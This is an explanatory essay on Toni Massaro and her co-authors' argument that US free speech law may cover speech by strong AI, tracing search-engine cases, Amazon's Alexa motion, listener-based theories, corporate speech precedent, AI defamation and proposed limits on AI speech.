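# Toni Massaro on whether AI speech could receive free speech protection

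## Toni Massaro and the free speech law behind her question

Toni M. Massaro is an American scholar of constitutional law. She co-wrote two law review articles, one with Helen Norton in 2016 and one with Norton and Margot Kaminski in 2017, on whether the free speech guarantee in the US Constitution could cover the words of an artificial intelligence (AI) that thinks for itself. They concluded that it may, finding surprisingly little in existing law to rule it out. They thought this result was strange and took that as a reason to examine the law more closely.

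Massaro joined the law faculty at Arizona in 1989 and served as its dean from 1999 to 2009, the first woman in the post, according to the University of Arizona's *Toni M. Massaro*. She became emerita in May 2025. Much of her other work concerns due process, equal protection and freedom of religion.

Norton and Kaminski are both law professors at the University of Colorado. Kaminski came to the project as the discussant when Massaro and Norton presented their paper at the We Robot conference in Florida on April 2, 2016 (University of Miami, *Helen Norton and Toni Massaro on 'Siriously?'*). The paper was published that fall as Massaro and Norton (2016), *Siri-ously?*. Kaminski then joined them to write the sequel, Massaro, Norton and Kaminski (2017), *Siri-ously 2.0*, which extends the argument and addresses objections to it.

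The conference abstract raised the question of whether the First Amendment would ever "protect" AI speech, but the verb was changed to "cover" in the journal abstract. To a free speech lawyer, "cover" is a considerably weaker claim.

### Coverage and protection

The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". It restrains government at every level but not private parties, so a newspaper that turns down an article has not violated it. Higby (2021), in *Navigating the Speech Rights of Autonomous Robots*, notes that the text does not specify "whom, or what" it protects. That omission is part of why people can ask whether it covers machines.

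In *Machine Speech*, Wu (2013) distinguishes two questions that a court must decide in a free speech case, and a speaker must succeed on both to win. The first is coverage, which is whether the First Amendment applies to the case. The second is protection, which is whether the challenged law fails the test that the First Amendment imposes.

Much communication falls outside the coverage of free speech law. Courts apply ordinary law to wills, contracts and navigational charts without free speech analysis, even though these are made of words and symbols. An act also isn't covered just because it sends a message. In a 1974 case about a student who taped a peace symbol to an American flag, the Supreme Court suggested asking whether the person intended a particular message and whether viewers would probably understand it. Wu objects that a political assassination would pass this test.

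The boundary of coverage can also change, as it did in 1976 when the Supreme Court extended the First Amendment to advertising. Norton (2018) explains in *Robotic Speakers and Human Listeners* that government may still ban misleading advertising outright, and may restrict truthful advertising if the restriction passes a moderately demanding test. Advertising is therefore covered but only partly protected. Fraud, defamation, incitement and true threats receive even less protection, and Higby lists them among the categories to which the Supreme Court denies the usual protection.

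For most other speech, how hard a law is to defend depends on whether it is content-based, meaning that it treats speech differently because of the subject or the ideas expressed. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to such a law, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. The government usually loses. Courts apply a test that is easier to meet when a law is content-neutral, such as a limit on the volume of loudspeakers. The tests differ because of a fear that officials will pick which ideas the public may hear. A government with that power can tilt a debate or silence its critics while claiming an admirable purpose.

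Coverage would therefore matter for AI even though it does not guarantee protection. If a machine's output is speech, a law aimed at its content may face the hardest test a court applies. Otherwise, a legislature can regulate the output much as it regulates ordinary products such as toasters.

### Why speech deserves protection

When precedent doesn't settle a question, judges and scholars go back to the reasons for having free speech rights. Norton sorts these reasons into positive and negative theories.

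Positive theories are based on the good that speech does. On the self-government theory, citizens need open discussion to run a democracy. On the "marketplace of ideas" theory, people gain knowledge when they can choose among many competing claims. On the autonomy theory, speech helps people make their own choices and, in one version, express who they are.

The negative theory justifies protecting speech on the ground that government is too dangerous and too self-interested to be trusted as a censor. This rationale does not depend on speech being valuable, so it supports protecting even worthless speech.

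Norton observes that nearly everything on this list serves listeners. She reads even the negative theory as mainly shielding the audience from the state. The exception is the version of autonomy theory that values a speaker's own self-expression. Reasons that rest on the listener do not obviously require the speaker to be human.

### The quarrel over search engines

Well before Massaro and Norton wrote about AI speech, lawyers were arguing about another kind of computer output, Google's search rankings. Search King, which sold its clients a higher place in Google's results, sued Google after it pushed those clients down. In May 2003 a federal court in Oklahoma sided with Google, holding that its rankings were opinions about the significance of websites and that the Constitution fully protected them.

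That reasoning was thin, and in 2012 Google commissioned a more thorough paper from Eugene Volokh, a free speech scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Donald Falk, a lawyer in private practice. Volokh told readers of his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, that he wrote it "as an advocate, and not as a disinterested academic". In *First Amendment Protection for Search Engine Search Results*, Volokh and Falk (2012) compare a search engine company, which decides which pages to list and in what order, to a newspaper editor, who decides which stories to run and which go on the front page. They argue that it makes no difference that a program does the ranking, because the company's engineers built their own judgments of what users want into the program. On this view, if Google chose to rank its own local reviews above those of its rival Yelp, that would also be a protected editorial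 choice.

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, answered in the *New York Times* that giving computers rights meant for humans would "elevate our machines above ourselves". In his longer article, *Machine Speech*, he argues more carefully and separates the machine's rights from those of its maker.

Wu relied on a case about a talking cat to address whether machines have speech rights of their own. A couple named Miles had trained their cat, Blackie, to utter a few English phrases for donations. When their city demanded a business license, they claimed, among other things, that the city had infringed Blackie's freedom of speech. In 1983 a federal appeals court refused to hear that claim because Blackie was not a "person", and added that he could in any case speak for himself. Corporations are not human either, yet the Supreme Court protects their speech generously. Wu reconciled the cases by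 arguing that courts respond to the quality of the expression, and above all to signs of intelligent choice behind it. He concluded that computers, like cats and unlike corporations, did not show such signs, "at least at this stage". That qualification matters because a test of intelligent choice would seem to favor a machine that really could deliberate.

Wu accepted that computer output can be speech and that its makers can have rights in it. A video game carries its designers' ideas, and they have rights in it as a novelist does in a book. But he argued that much software is more like a typewriter, whose manufacturer has no rights in the novels people type on it. Courts tend to withhold protection from those who merely carry other people's messages and from information that works as a tool. Without a limit of this kind, he pointed out, a car alarm would count as a speaker, because it "decides"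 when to sound and everyone understands what it means.

He found search engines a hard case and thought the newspaper analogy failed. An editor knowingly selects the articles, usually commissions them, and stands behind the result, while Google indexes millions of pages it has not endorsed. People repeat what the *Washington Post* said about a subject, but nobody who finds a website through Google reports what Google said. This argument seems right for a list of links, but it is weaker for a machine that composes its own answers, since people do repeat what a chatbot said.

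A court addressed the dispute in March 2014 in *Zhang v. Baidu.com*. Pro-democracy activists in New York had sued Baidu, the Chinese search company, for $16 million, alleging that it deliberately kept their writings out of its US search results. Judge Jesse Furman dismissed the case, relying on Supreme Court decisions that let a newspaper refuse to print a politician's reply and let parade organizers choose who marches. The activists objected that theirs was a private lawsuit and involved no government censorship. Furman answered that a court uses government power when it awards damages for the content of speech.

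Furman quoted Volokh at length and called the case for broad immunity strong, but he declined to decide whether it was correct. The ruling is still often treated as a win for Volokh. The activists lost because their own complaint described Baidu as making deliberate political choices. Furman left open whether general laws such as antitrust could apply to search engines, and whether a company could be liable for false statements about its results. Andrews (2018) reports in *First Amendment Protections For Internet Company / AI "Speech"* that another trial court later used similar reasoning to protect Google's removal of websites.

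The most important part of *Zhang* for a thinking machine is a short passage on automation. Furman wrote that it did not matter that software produced the results, because "the algorithms themselves were written by human beings". Volokh also finds speech in a computer's output by tracing it back to people.

### Amazon's Alexa motion

The first dispute over a talking machine to draw wide notice arose from a murder case in Bentonville, Arkansas. Victor Collins died in a hot tub at James Bates's home there in November 2015, and prosecutors charged Bates with murder. In the kitchen, police found an Amazon Echo, a speaker that listens for a wake word and answers questions in the voice of Amazon's assistant, Alexa. They obtained a warrant for any recordings it had made over a 48-hour period. Amazon gave them Bates's account details and purchase history but withheld the recordings.

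On February 17, 2017, after the state announced that it would enforce the warrant, Amazon asked the court to quash it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Amazon, gives the fullest account of the motion on its website. Amazon argued that both a user's questions to Alexa and Alexa's answers were protected speech. It said the answers were protected because they could contain books, music or podcasts that the user had asked for, and also because they were Amazon's own speech, just as search results are the speech of a search company. Amazon argued that the police should therefore have to show a compelling need for the recordings and a real connection between them and the crime.

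No judge ruled on any of this. Bates agreed to release the recordings, Amazon handed them over, and the court canceled the March 8 hearing. His lawyer, Kathleen Zellner, said in a statement carried by FindLaw that it "would be pointless to litigate this issue". Even a ruling for Amazon might have settled less than the publicity implied, because the motion concerned what police must show before they can read a record of speech, not whether a legislature may regulate what Alexa tells its users.

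The publicity also blurred whose rights Amazon was claiming. Amazon claimed rights for its customers and itself, not for the device, but Vogeler's article on the motion was headlined "Do Robots Have Free Speech? Amazon Says: Yes." Massaro's comment, which the article quotes from *Forbes*, correctly treated Amazon as the speaker: "As long as Alexa can be seen as Amazon ..."

She and her co-authors explained the distinction in *Slate* that March, in an article that Low (2017) reposted as *Does Amazon's Alexa Have Free Speech Rights?* The Alexa of 2017 was weak AI. It gave a narrow range of responses to a narrow range of requests, and its behavior could be traced to its programmers' choices. Courts could protect such output as an extension of the programmers' rights, without deciding whether machines have rights of their own. *Siri-ously 2.0* defines strong AI as "as-yet-hypothetical machines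 that can actually think" and explicitly makes no prediction about whether anyone will build one.

Those definitions leave a wide gap between them. Higby classifies even self-driving cars as weak AI, but she also notes that a system that learns from data can produce output its developers neither wrote nor intended. Today's chatbots raise the same difficulty. *The Listener's First Amendment* describes a lawsuit over a companion chatbot in which the judge was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

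Massaro and Norton ask about the far end of this range, where we could no longer comfortably call the speech ours and no one could locate a human creator to hold to account. Amazon's argument does not help there. According to the *Slate* article, as a strong Alexa's behavior drifted from anything its programmers had in mind, the comparison with an editor would break down, and a judge could no longer point to the engineers as Furman did. Courts would then have to rely on theories of why speech deserves protection at all.

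## The case that the First Amendment could cover AI speech

Massaro and her co-authors do not argue that machines deserve rights. They argue that the usual reasons for protecting speech have little to do with who is speaking, so a court that followed those reasons would have trouble stopping at human beings. As a set of premises, the argument of the two articles runs:

1. When precedent does not settle whether something counts as speech, courts look to the reasons for having free speech rights.
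2. Nearly all of those reasons concern either what listeners gain from speech or the danger of letting government control it.
3. Speech by a strong AI could benefit human listeners in the same ways, and officials could suppress it from the same bad motives.
4. Existing case law does not clearly require a human speaker. Corporations already have speech rights, and judges do not ask what a speaker feels.
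5. One theory, which values speech as the speaker's self-expression, does point toward humans. But courts do not rely on that theory alone, and a future AI might satisfy it.

Therefore the First Amendment may cover speech by a strong AI.

Massaro and her co-authors argue only that the First Amendment may cover AI speech. Massaro and Norton found "surprisingly few barriers" to coverage, which is weaker than finding that the law requires it, and they called the outcomes they described "possible, but not inevitable". In the abstract of the sequel, Massaro and colleagues open with the looser phrase "may protect", but then discuss coverage.

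Later writers often drop these qualifications. *AI & Freedom of Speech*, a 2026 preprint, describes Massaro and Norton as arguing that AI speech "is protected". Duncan (2018) ends *Alexa's Constitutional Rights* by suggesting that the reader's Alexa may soon have constitutional rights, although Massaro and Norton used Alexa as their example of weak AI.

### A news story with no human author

The *Slate* article that Low reposted mentions news stories written by AI. Suppose that a strong AI reads a city's public contracts on its own initiative and publishes a story reporting that the mayor's brother has won most of the paving work. No editor assigned the story and no programmer foresaw it. Massaro and Norton, in a passage Duncan quotes, call such speech "*theirs*, not *ours*, with no human creator or director in sight". Suppose the state then bans AI-written news about public officials. If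 the story is speech, the state must justify the ban under the First Amendment.

Under the self-government theory, it is hard to see why the author matters. The philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn held that democracy does not require everyone to speak, only that "everything worth saying shall be said". Voters can use the paving story no matter who wrote it. Massaro and Norton concluded that on Meiklejohn's view a strong AI's speech should be treated no worse than a human's "provided that its speech contributes to the democratic process", as Higby quotes them. Other democratic theories offer less support for protecting AI speech. The legal scholar Jack Balkin values free speech because it gives ordinary people a fair chance to take part in making their culture. A story written by a machine doesn't directly give anyone that chance, though people may well use it when they argue with one another.

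The marketplace theory supports coverage more easily, since the story adds a claim that people can check and dispute. The claim need not be true. John Stuart Mill thought false opinions were useful because people see the truth more clearly when it collides with error. Jared Schroeder, whom Higby cites, describes a more serious concern, that machines could flood the market, push out human discussion and leave citizens with a false picture of what the public thinks. One accurate story about a mayor would not do this, but fifty thousand variants of it might. But human propagandists can also flood a debate, and their leaflets still count as speech, so this looks more like a reason to regulate AI speech than a reason to deny that it is speech.

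The story serves the reader's autonomy because a resident can use it to decide how to vote or whether to trust the mayor. Massaro and Norton wrote that machines "can and do produce information relevant to human listeners' autonomous decision-making". A ban would take away a human resident's choice of what to read, even if the reporter is not human.

*Siri-ously 2.0* gives a harder example, in which an AI influenced by Tolstoy writes novels about the 2016 election. It argues that blocking their publication would interfere with readers' "information-gathering, self-construction, and thought". Facts about paving contracts are useful from any source, but some readers of novels want contact with another mind and might feel cheated to learn that a machine wrote the book. That objection is somewhat weaker against strong AI, which by definition can think, but it shows that the value of speech to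 listeners sometimes depends on who produced it.

The negative theory gives perhaps the most direct support. Someone who distrusts officials would expect them to ban AI-written news about themselves, and would find their motive just as suspect if the ban applied to human reporters. The Supreme Court has increasingly reasoned this way. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), for example, it declined to treat a statement as unprotected merely because it was false.

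The authors take this theory far, suggesting in a passage Higby quotes that it "may even support coverage of future AI-to-AI speech" if officials restricted that speech out of a desire to suppress its content or viewpoint. This is hard to reconcile with Norton's reading of the negative theory as mainly protecting the audience, because two machines talking to each other may have no human audience. Distrust of government is also not a test for what counts as speech. Officials could regulate toasters for corrupt reasons, but that would not make a toaster a speaker. A court would first have to decide that the machines were communicating in the relevant sense, which is easy for a news story but much harder for two trading programs exchanging prices.

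### Speaker autonomy and human liberty

All of this leaves out autonomy theory's concern with the speaker's own self-expression, the exception Norton acknowledges. The paving story is self-expression only if the AI has a self.

Massaro and Norton described autonomy theories as "arguably the most promising and most potentially limiting" source of speech rights for strong AI. If a machine had an autonomy worth respecting, it would have its own claim to speech rights, not just one derived from its readers. Many people would say that a machine lacks something this claim requires, such as a soul, consciousness, intentionality, feelings, interests or free will. In 1992 the legal scholar Lawrence Solum examined these objections and concluded that the absence of these qualities did not rule out constitutional rights for a machine. On feelings, he argued that if a computational model can explain the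 human mind, emotion might also turn out to be a computational process.

One of the authors' two answers to this problem is that listeners have autonomy too, so a theory built on autonomy still gives a court reason to cover the story. This is right, but it does not answer someone who thinks only the speaker's autonomy matters. The answer succeeds only if a court may base coverage on any one of several theories. Courts have drawn on all of them, so the assumption is reasonable as a description of how judges behave.

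The other answer is that a future AI might show enough signs of personhood to qualify as a speaker in its own right. Higby writes that this could happen if society changes its idea of who counts as a person, or if machines come to meet the existing one. Norton adds that as AI speech becomes more common and more valuable, defenders of the theory will face pressure to specify which speakers they mean.

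If coverage rests on listeners, a court never needs to know whether the AI has an inner life. That becomes the main question if coverage rests on personhood, and the court would then be finding a right that belongs to the machine. The listener argument is much less demanding, and most of the case for coverage depends on it.

A deeper disagreement comes from the work of C. Edwin Baker, a free speech theorist who died before either article appeared. In *Could There Be Free Speech for Electronic Sheep?*, a review of *Siri-ously 2.0* for the online legal journal Jotwell, Bartow (2017) recalls that Baker long insisted that the First Amendment's central purpose is to promote *human* liberty. She imagines him writing a "far feistier" review than hers that challenged the authors to put human liberty back at the center of the law.

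Bartow does not think Baker's view refutes the article. She finds that the article's main claim, that real human beings matter little in most free speech theory, "rings true". Her reading seems right, because Baker was arguing about what the First Amendment is for, while Massaro and her co-authors were describing where the law's current reasoning leads. Both could be correct, in which case the law has gone wrong. It is also unclear how much a commitment to human liberty would exclude from protection. It would presumably prevent a machine from holding speech rights for its own sake. But a resident whom the state forbids to read the paving story has also lost some liberty, so a follower of Baker might object to the ban while denying that the AI has any rights.

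Alexander Tsesis, a constitutional scholar, applies a position close to Baker's to present-day systems. According to Stanford Law School's *The Declaration In the Age of General Purpose AI*, he argues that the Declaration of Independence ties rights to consciousness, moral agency and the capacity to take part in a republic, so AI systems do not have rights and should not gain them. He also warns that, in practice, treating language models as protected speakers could push courts to apply strict scrutiny to ordinary rules, such as labeling requirements for synthetic content.

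### Callous speakers and corporations

A court could use free speech theories to support coverage. The authors also had to show that no existing rule prevents it, and they considered whether emotions and bodies might distinguish human speakers from machines.

The authors argued in *Slate* that a machine's lack of shame, sympathy or conviction need not disqualify it as a speaker, because courts do not decide free speech cases by asking whether the speaker is "caring or shame-filled". The law protects a bigot who enjoys the pain he causes as fully as a speaker who agonizes over every word. Bartow, summarizing the longer version of this argument, writes that free speech law also protects cruel and racist speech regardless of the emotional damage it might do. She reports that the authors also argue AI is getting better at handling emotion in any case.

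This is a good reply to the view that courts test for feeling, but a weaker one to the view that they have never needed to. Judges do not ask human speakers to prove that they can feel shame, but they may assume that they can. A callous person has that capacity and ignores it, which is different from lacking it. So the cases show that particular emotions are irrelevant, and they leave open whether the capacity for emotion matters.

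Corporations provide the stronger evidence, because they have speech rights despite having no bodies or feelings. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a state could not stop banks and other companies from spending money to influence a referendum. It reasoned that the value of speech in informing the public "does not depend upon the identity of its source". In *Citizens United* (2010), the Court struck down limits on corporate election spending. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in a concurrence that the First Amendment "is written in terms of 'speech,' not speakers". If the identity of the source does not matter, it should not matter that a machine produced the paving story.

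A court can protect speech without first deciding whether the speaker has rights. In the Hoover Institution's *AI And Free Speech*, Eugene Volokh describes a 1965 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that held back communist propaganda mailed from abroad unless the American addressee asked for it. The Court ruled that the law interfered with the rights of the Americans who would receive the mail. It did not decide whether the foreign senders, some of them governments, had First Amendment rights, and Volokh notes that the question is still not fully resolved.

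But people wrote the propaganda, and people run corporations. Kate Crawford, a scholar of communication and technology at the University of Southern California, emphasizes this difference in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* (2026). She suggests that the corporate cases rest on the unstated premise that a corporation gathers and passes on the views of identifiable people, such as its shareholders, directors and officers. On that reading, the First Amendment protects those people's expression, and the corporation is only a vehicle for it.

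Crawford illustrates the point with a man who tells an AI system to "take down all politicians who want to regulate AI." The system then chooses the targets, writes thousands of attack messages, tests them against each other and decides where to post them. When a company runs a political advertisement, someone there has approved the message, but here the man chose only the goal and no person chose any of the messages. The AI in the paving example is even less like a corporation, because no one gave it the goal.

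The language of the cases gives Crawford considerable support. The majority in *Citizens United* described corporations as "associations of citizens". Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote in 2024 that corporations have First Amendment rights and described them as "composed of human beings with First Amendment rights". Even Scalia's concurrence, which seems the most favorable to AI speech, lists speakers made up of individuals: single individuals, partnerships of individuals, and unincorporated and incorporated associations of individuals. The same is true of the speakers named in *Bellotti*, which are corporations, associations, unions and individuals. When the justices wrote that the source does not matter, they were writing about sources made up of people.

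One version of the analogy survives this objection. The legal scholar Robert Post holds that corporations have no original speech rights but still contribute to public discourse as speakers. Massaro and Norton extended his reasoning to AI: a machine contributes in the same way when it produces information useful to people who want to take part in public debate. On this account, the people who matter are the readers, and the paving story has readers. According to Bartow, the sequel similarly suggests that it may be enough for humans to be in the background as beneficiaries.

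The corporate cases refute the claim that only a human can be a speaker under the First Amendment, but they do not establish, as critics fear, that speech can be protected with no humans behind it. The Court was not considering such a speaker. The argument for that further step has to rely on what listeners gain and on distrust of government, and it is only as strong as those theories.

Any flaws in corporate speech law also weaken the analogy. *The Disembodied First Amendment* (2023) argues that strong protection for corporate and commercial speech rests on "artifices", including dubious precedents and assumptions, and that the law is becoming detached from human speakers and listeners. If the Supreme Court agreed and cut back corporate speech rights, the case for AI coverage would lose its best-known precedent. For now, opponents of AI rights take the analogy seriously. Ehrett (2026), in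 a critical paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, identifies corporate rights as one of two existing lines of authority that could plausibly support an argument for AI personhood.

### What AI reveals about free speech law

In the first article, Massaro and Norton mostly ask whether the law could cover AI speech. The sequel focuses more on what it would mean if it could. Massaro and colleagues use strong AI as a kind of test. They remove the human speaker from an ordinary free speech case, leave everything else the same, and see which reasons for protecting the speech still hold. If nearly all of them do, the legal reasoning depended very little on the human speaker.

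Massaro and her coauthors think there is a "surprising lack of humanness" at the core of First Amendment law. They argue that the law has developed to permit extensions that may seem "exceedingly odd, counterintuitive, and perhaps even dangerous", and that this "is not a feature of the new technologies, but of free speech law". Their test is a thought experiment, so it does not require a strong AI to exist.

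Kaminski has kept to this view in later work. In *Constructing AI Speech*, Kaminski and Jones (2023) write that AI systems "do not in some abstract sense disrupt the law" and urge policymakers to start from the values they want to serve rather than the technology.

A reader can respond to the result of the test by accepting that AI speech is covered, since the accepted reasons support that conclusion, or by finding the conclusion so implausible that one of the reasons must be wrong. The authors allow either response, and in the first article they hoped that thinking about AI might inspire "rethinking of the free speech theory and doctrine" that made such outcomes plausible. Salib (2024), who rejects the conclusion, warns that if scholars who defend it are right, the consequences for lawmaking "could be dire", because Congress is already considering safety rules for AI.

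The test can't easily distinguish a requirement that the law lacks from one that nobody has had to write down. Judges rarely mention that a speaker must be human, but until recently they had little reason to. Crawford points out that the landmark cases all concerned people who chose to say particular things, and she cites *Siri-ously 2.0* itself for the observation that free speech theory has historically presumed human speakers. A court that faced the paving story could make that presumption a rule.

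Massaro and her co-authors do not deny that a court could do this, which is one reason they write "may", but they doubt it could explain the rule well. In a passage Norton quotes, they wrote that the Supreme Court's current theory and doctrine "already make it difficult to articulate convincing limiting principles". A judge who excluded the machine because it is a machine would have to explain why the source of speech matters here when the Court said in *Bellotti* that it does not. The judge would also have to tell the mayor's constituents why they may not read about the paving contracts.

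## The authors' limits on AI speech rights

If judges would struggle to explain why free speech law should exclude a machine, they might struggle to exclude anything, since a sailor learns something from the waves just as residents do from the AI's paving story. Massaro and her co-authors addressed this objection, along with practical ones about how anyone could sue a machine. They also proposed limits on AI speech rights, based on the same concern for listeners that supports covering AI speech.

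### Cats, waves and protest marches

In the *Slate* article that Low reposted, the authors answer that AI uses words, so people are more likely to find a message in its output than in a meow or the crash of surf. They add that people often build AI to communicate, and that it may replace human communication. Ann Bartow writes in her Jotwell review that the authors give a similar answer in the sequel, where they argue that people intend computers, unlike animals, to serve human informational needs.

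Courts protect wordless music, and Blackie the talking cat used words, so words can't be the whole test. Purpose separates AI from nature more clearly. But the purpose belongs to the people who built the machine, so this answer relies on human creators, and the case for strong AI speech was supposed to work without them. The purpose test would be hard to apply to a machine built to schedule paving crews that took up journalism on its own. The authors offer these points as reasons for treating AI differently, not as a definition of speech, and that is probably enough to distinguish AI from cats and waves. The sailor's example still shows that benefiting listeners isn't enough to make something speech.

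An AI might also dance, build things or stage a protest march. The authors expect courts to treat such acts as they already do flag burning, parades, software and 3D printing, by separating the message from any harm unrelated to it. According to Bartow, the sequel predicts that much of what AI produces will look like expressive conduct "or something similar" rather than pure speech. If so, government would have more room to regulate that output than if it were pure speech.

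A court took this approach to software in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a case discussed in *AI speech is protected but not immune from liability*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The court accepted that computer code was speech. But it applied intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for a government to satisfy than strict scrutiny, because the law targeted the program's function of bypassing the copy protection on DVDs.

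The line is harder to draw when a product only talks. In the companion chatbot lawsuit, a mother named Garcia claimed that a chatbot's words had caused her son's death. The plaintiffs argued that the product's design was faulty, citing problems such as missing age-related safeguards. AEI considers the design label irrelevant because the alleged harm came entirely from what the chatbot said. This seems right about damages for particular sentences, but it is less convincing about a missing age check, which a legislature could require of every companion chatbot regardless of what it says.

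### Suing a machine

Suppose the paving story is false and the mayor sues for defamation. Daily Journal's *AI defamation suits test anti-SLAPP shields and speaker rights* explains that a public figure must show by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A private person may need to show only negligence. If a machine has no state of mind, the mayor can never meet the standard for public figures, and the AI would be freer to damage reputations than a human reporter.

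Bartow reports that the authors think courts might find a way around the problem. Grimmelmann, in *The Defamation Machine*, suggests one by asking why computers can't be liable for defamation if corporations can. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because courts find a corporation's knowledge in the minds of its employees, and a strong AI has no employees. But a strong AI can think by definition, so it might well know that its story is false. The problem is most serious for a machine too independent for anyone to trace its words to a person but too simple to know anything.

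So far, plaintiffs have avoided this puzzle by suing the company. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Because the defendant was the company, the court could apply ordinary defamation principles and did not have to decide what ChatGPT knew. Plaintiffs would not have that option in the case Massaro and Norton imagine, where no human creator is apparent.

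A lawsuit also needs a defendant that the law recognizes. The authors suggest that judges could treat an AI as a "dependent legal person", which takes part in legal proceedings through somebody else, much as a child sues through a guardian. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, describes later statutes in Idaho and Utah that bar courts, agencies and lawmakers from recognizing AI as a legal person, and expects more such laws as campaigns for nonhuman rights continue. These laws remove a way of holding the machine responsible, but they do not defeat the listener argument for coverage, since a state cannot narrow the federal Constitution and a human reader could still challenge a ban.

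If the mayor won, the AI might have no money to pay damages. As Bartow summarizes the sequel, someone could unplug it instead. But in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court held that a state could not shut down a newspaper for printing defamatory articles, because that would also suppress whatever it printed next. An AI that published one false story might also publish a thousand accurate ones, and if free speech coverage exists for the sake of readers, they would strongly object to losing those. An order to retract the story or stop repeating it would fit the authors' theory better.

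### Regulation for the listener's sake

The authors' main limit on AI speech rights comes from the same theory that supports those rights. Massaro and Norton observed in 2016 that free speech law provides a basis for both protecting and regulating nonhuman speech to serve human listeners. In *Slate*, they and Kaminski wrote that when an AI is deceptive or dangerous, "there is a stronger justification for the government to intervene" than when the speaker is a human with rights.

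When a person speaks, a court has to consider the speaker's freedom as well as the audience's interest in listening, so the speaker may have a claim even when the speech does the audience no good. If an AI has no rights of its own, only the audience's interest remains. Deception damages that interest, so on this account a court would have little to weigh against a law that forbids a machine to deceive.

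However, this leaves out the negative theory, which rests on distrust of officials. In *Alvarez*, the defendant had lied about winning the Medal of Honor. If a machine told the same lie, no one's self-expression would be at stake. But the justices also worried about letting government decide which falsehoods to punish, and that worry would apply just as strongly to the machine's lie. A mayor who wanted to suppress the paving story would very likely say that it deceived the public. The authors' limit therefore works best where the deception is easy to prove and officials have little to gain from suppressing the speech.

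Their example fits that description. They imagine a strong AI version of Hello Barbie, a talking doll that Mattel sold in 2015, that tries to sell a child candy or an upgrade. The pitch is probably speech, because the doll uses words the child understands and the First Amendment covers advertising. Coverage does not rule out regulation, however, and the authors say government "may have a strong interest in intervening." The rules for advertising suggest how far government could go.

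Those rules come from *Central Hudson*, a 1980 Supreme Court case about a utility company's advertising. Unless an advertisement is misleading or concerns illegal activity, a government that restricts it must show that the restriction directly advances a substantial government interest and is no more extensive than necessary. If the doll falsely tells a five-year-old that it will die without the upgrade, a state could forbid the claim outright. If the doll truthfully says that the upgrade costs ten dollars and adds new songs, the state needs a better justification. Protecting small children from sales pitches by a toy they consider a friend is a plausible one. A ban on such pitches by talking toys might pass, but a ban on the toys themselves would almost certainly go too far. If the state forbade the doll to discuss evolution, it would be regulating ideas rather than advertising, and courts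 would apply the strictest test.

The example is easier than most because a child is listening and the doll is selling something. It also assumes that the words belong to the doll. If they belong to Mattel, the speaker again has rights of its own, and the authors' special reason for regulating AI no longer applies. Companies have a strong incentive to claim the words as their own. Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that AI firms make protected editorial choices when they select training data, set alignment objectives and shape guardrails.

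### Commercial and professional speech as models

The authors' other model is professionals' speech to their clients. Norton explains that governments sometimes forbid professionals from giving inaccurate or harmful advice, and require them to disclose certain facts, to protect clients and patients. People who ask an AI about a rash or a lease are in a similar position, since they usually can't check the answer.

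Free speech law treats books differently from professional advice. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* (Tone, 2026) recounts the case of two foragers who relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* in 1988, ate what it identified as safe, and needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher, and a federal appeals court rejected their claim. A doctor who gave a patient the same assurance would be in serious legal trouble. An AI seems closer to the doctor when it looks at a photograph of someone's mushroom and tells them to eat it, and closer to the book when it writes a general guide to mushrooms. The professional model has also become weaker since the authors proposed it, because the Supreme Court declined in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) to treat professional speech as a separate category with less protection.

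Bartow found both models "only partly reassuring". She called the regulation of commercial speech a "thorny, confusing doctrinal morass" and complained that the authors did not explain why courts would do better with AI. She was also puzzled by their suggestion that courts might find limits that address only the unique challenges of AI speech, because it seemed to lead toward distinctions based on content, which courts normally distrust in free speech cases. Courts could probably manage easy cases like the doll. Her criticism is stronger for an AI that mixes advice, conversation and selling in a single reply, because a judge would first have to decide which rules applied to which sentence.

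Norton worries instead that companies have learned to use the commercial model against the consumers it was meant to help. The Supreme Court began protecting advertising so that consumers could get useful information, but Norton describes businesses now invoking that protection to attack privacy laws that limit the use of personal data in marketing, and laws that require companies to disclose truthful information. She cites the legal scholar Tamara Piety, who calls this a "bait-and-switch" because the Court offered protection for the listener's sake and then put the speaker at the center. The same could happen to AI speech. Barthold also begins with listeners, citing their right to receive information "regardless of source", but concludes that they should judge AI output for themselves.

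### Norton's reply to *Robotica*

Norton's 2018 article also discusses the danger of appealing to listeners in general terms. It responds to *Robotica*, in which the free speech scholars Collins and Skover (2018) argue that it is irrelevant whether a robot is human or has intentions, as long as a human experiences its speech as meaningful. They call this "intentionless free speech". Their subject is wider than strong AI. The critical essay *Against Theory, now with bots! On the Persistent Fallacy of Intentionless Speech* points out that they mean the ordinary output of computers, such as Google search results.

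In FIRE's *'So to Speak' podcast transcript*, Collins and Skover draw on a school of literary criticism which holds that readers create the meaning of a text to argue for coverage. They find the same idea in obscenity law, where courts ask about a work's value to the viewer, not to the pornographer. To decide whether the speech is protected, they would weigh its usefulness to receivers against the harm it does, and a robot would have no more right than a human to defame or defraud.

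The legal scholar James Grimmelmann accepted their starting point about listeners but denied that utility follows from it, according to the abstract of his response on his blog, The Laboratorium (2018). The podcast's host says Grimmelmann also objected that speech would end up "eating the world", because flicking a light switch sends a signal just as Morse code does. Skover replied that nobody sees an ordinary light bulb as expression, but that a lantern warning of a British attack would be speech even if a robot held it.

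Norton agrees that free speech law is largely about listeners, and asks what follows if it is "listeners all the way down". She answers that more speech is not always better for them. Robots make it easy to produce speech in large volumes, and people can use that speech to deceive, harass or drown out others. She cites the automated accounts that spread Russian propaganda during the 2016 US election, and research on a Chinese government strategy that relies more on distracting people from forbidden material than on deleting it. In both cases the audience receives more messages and may be worse informed.

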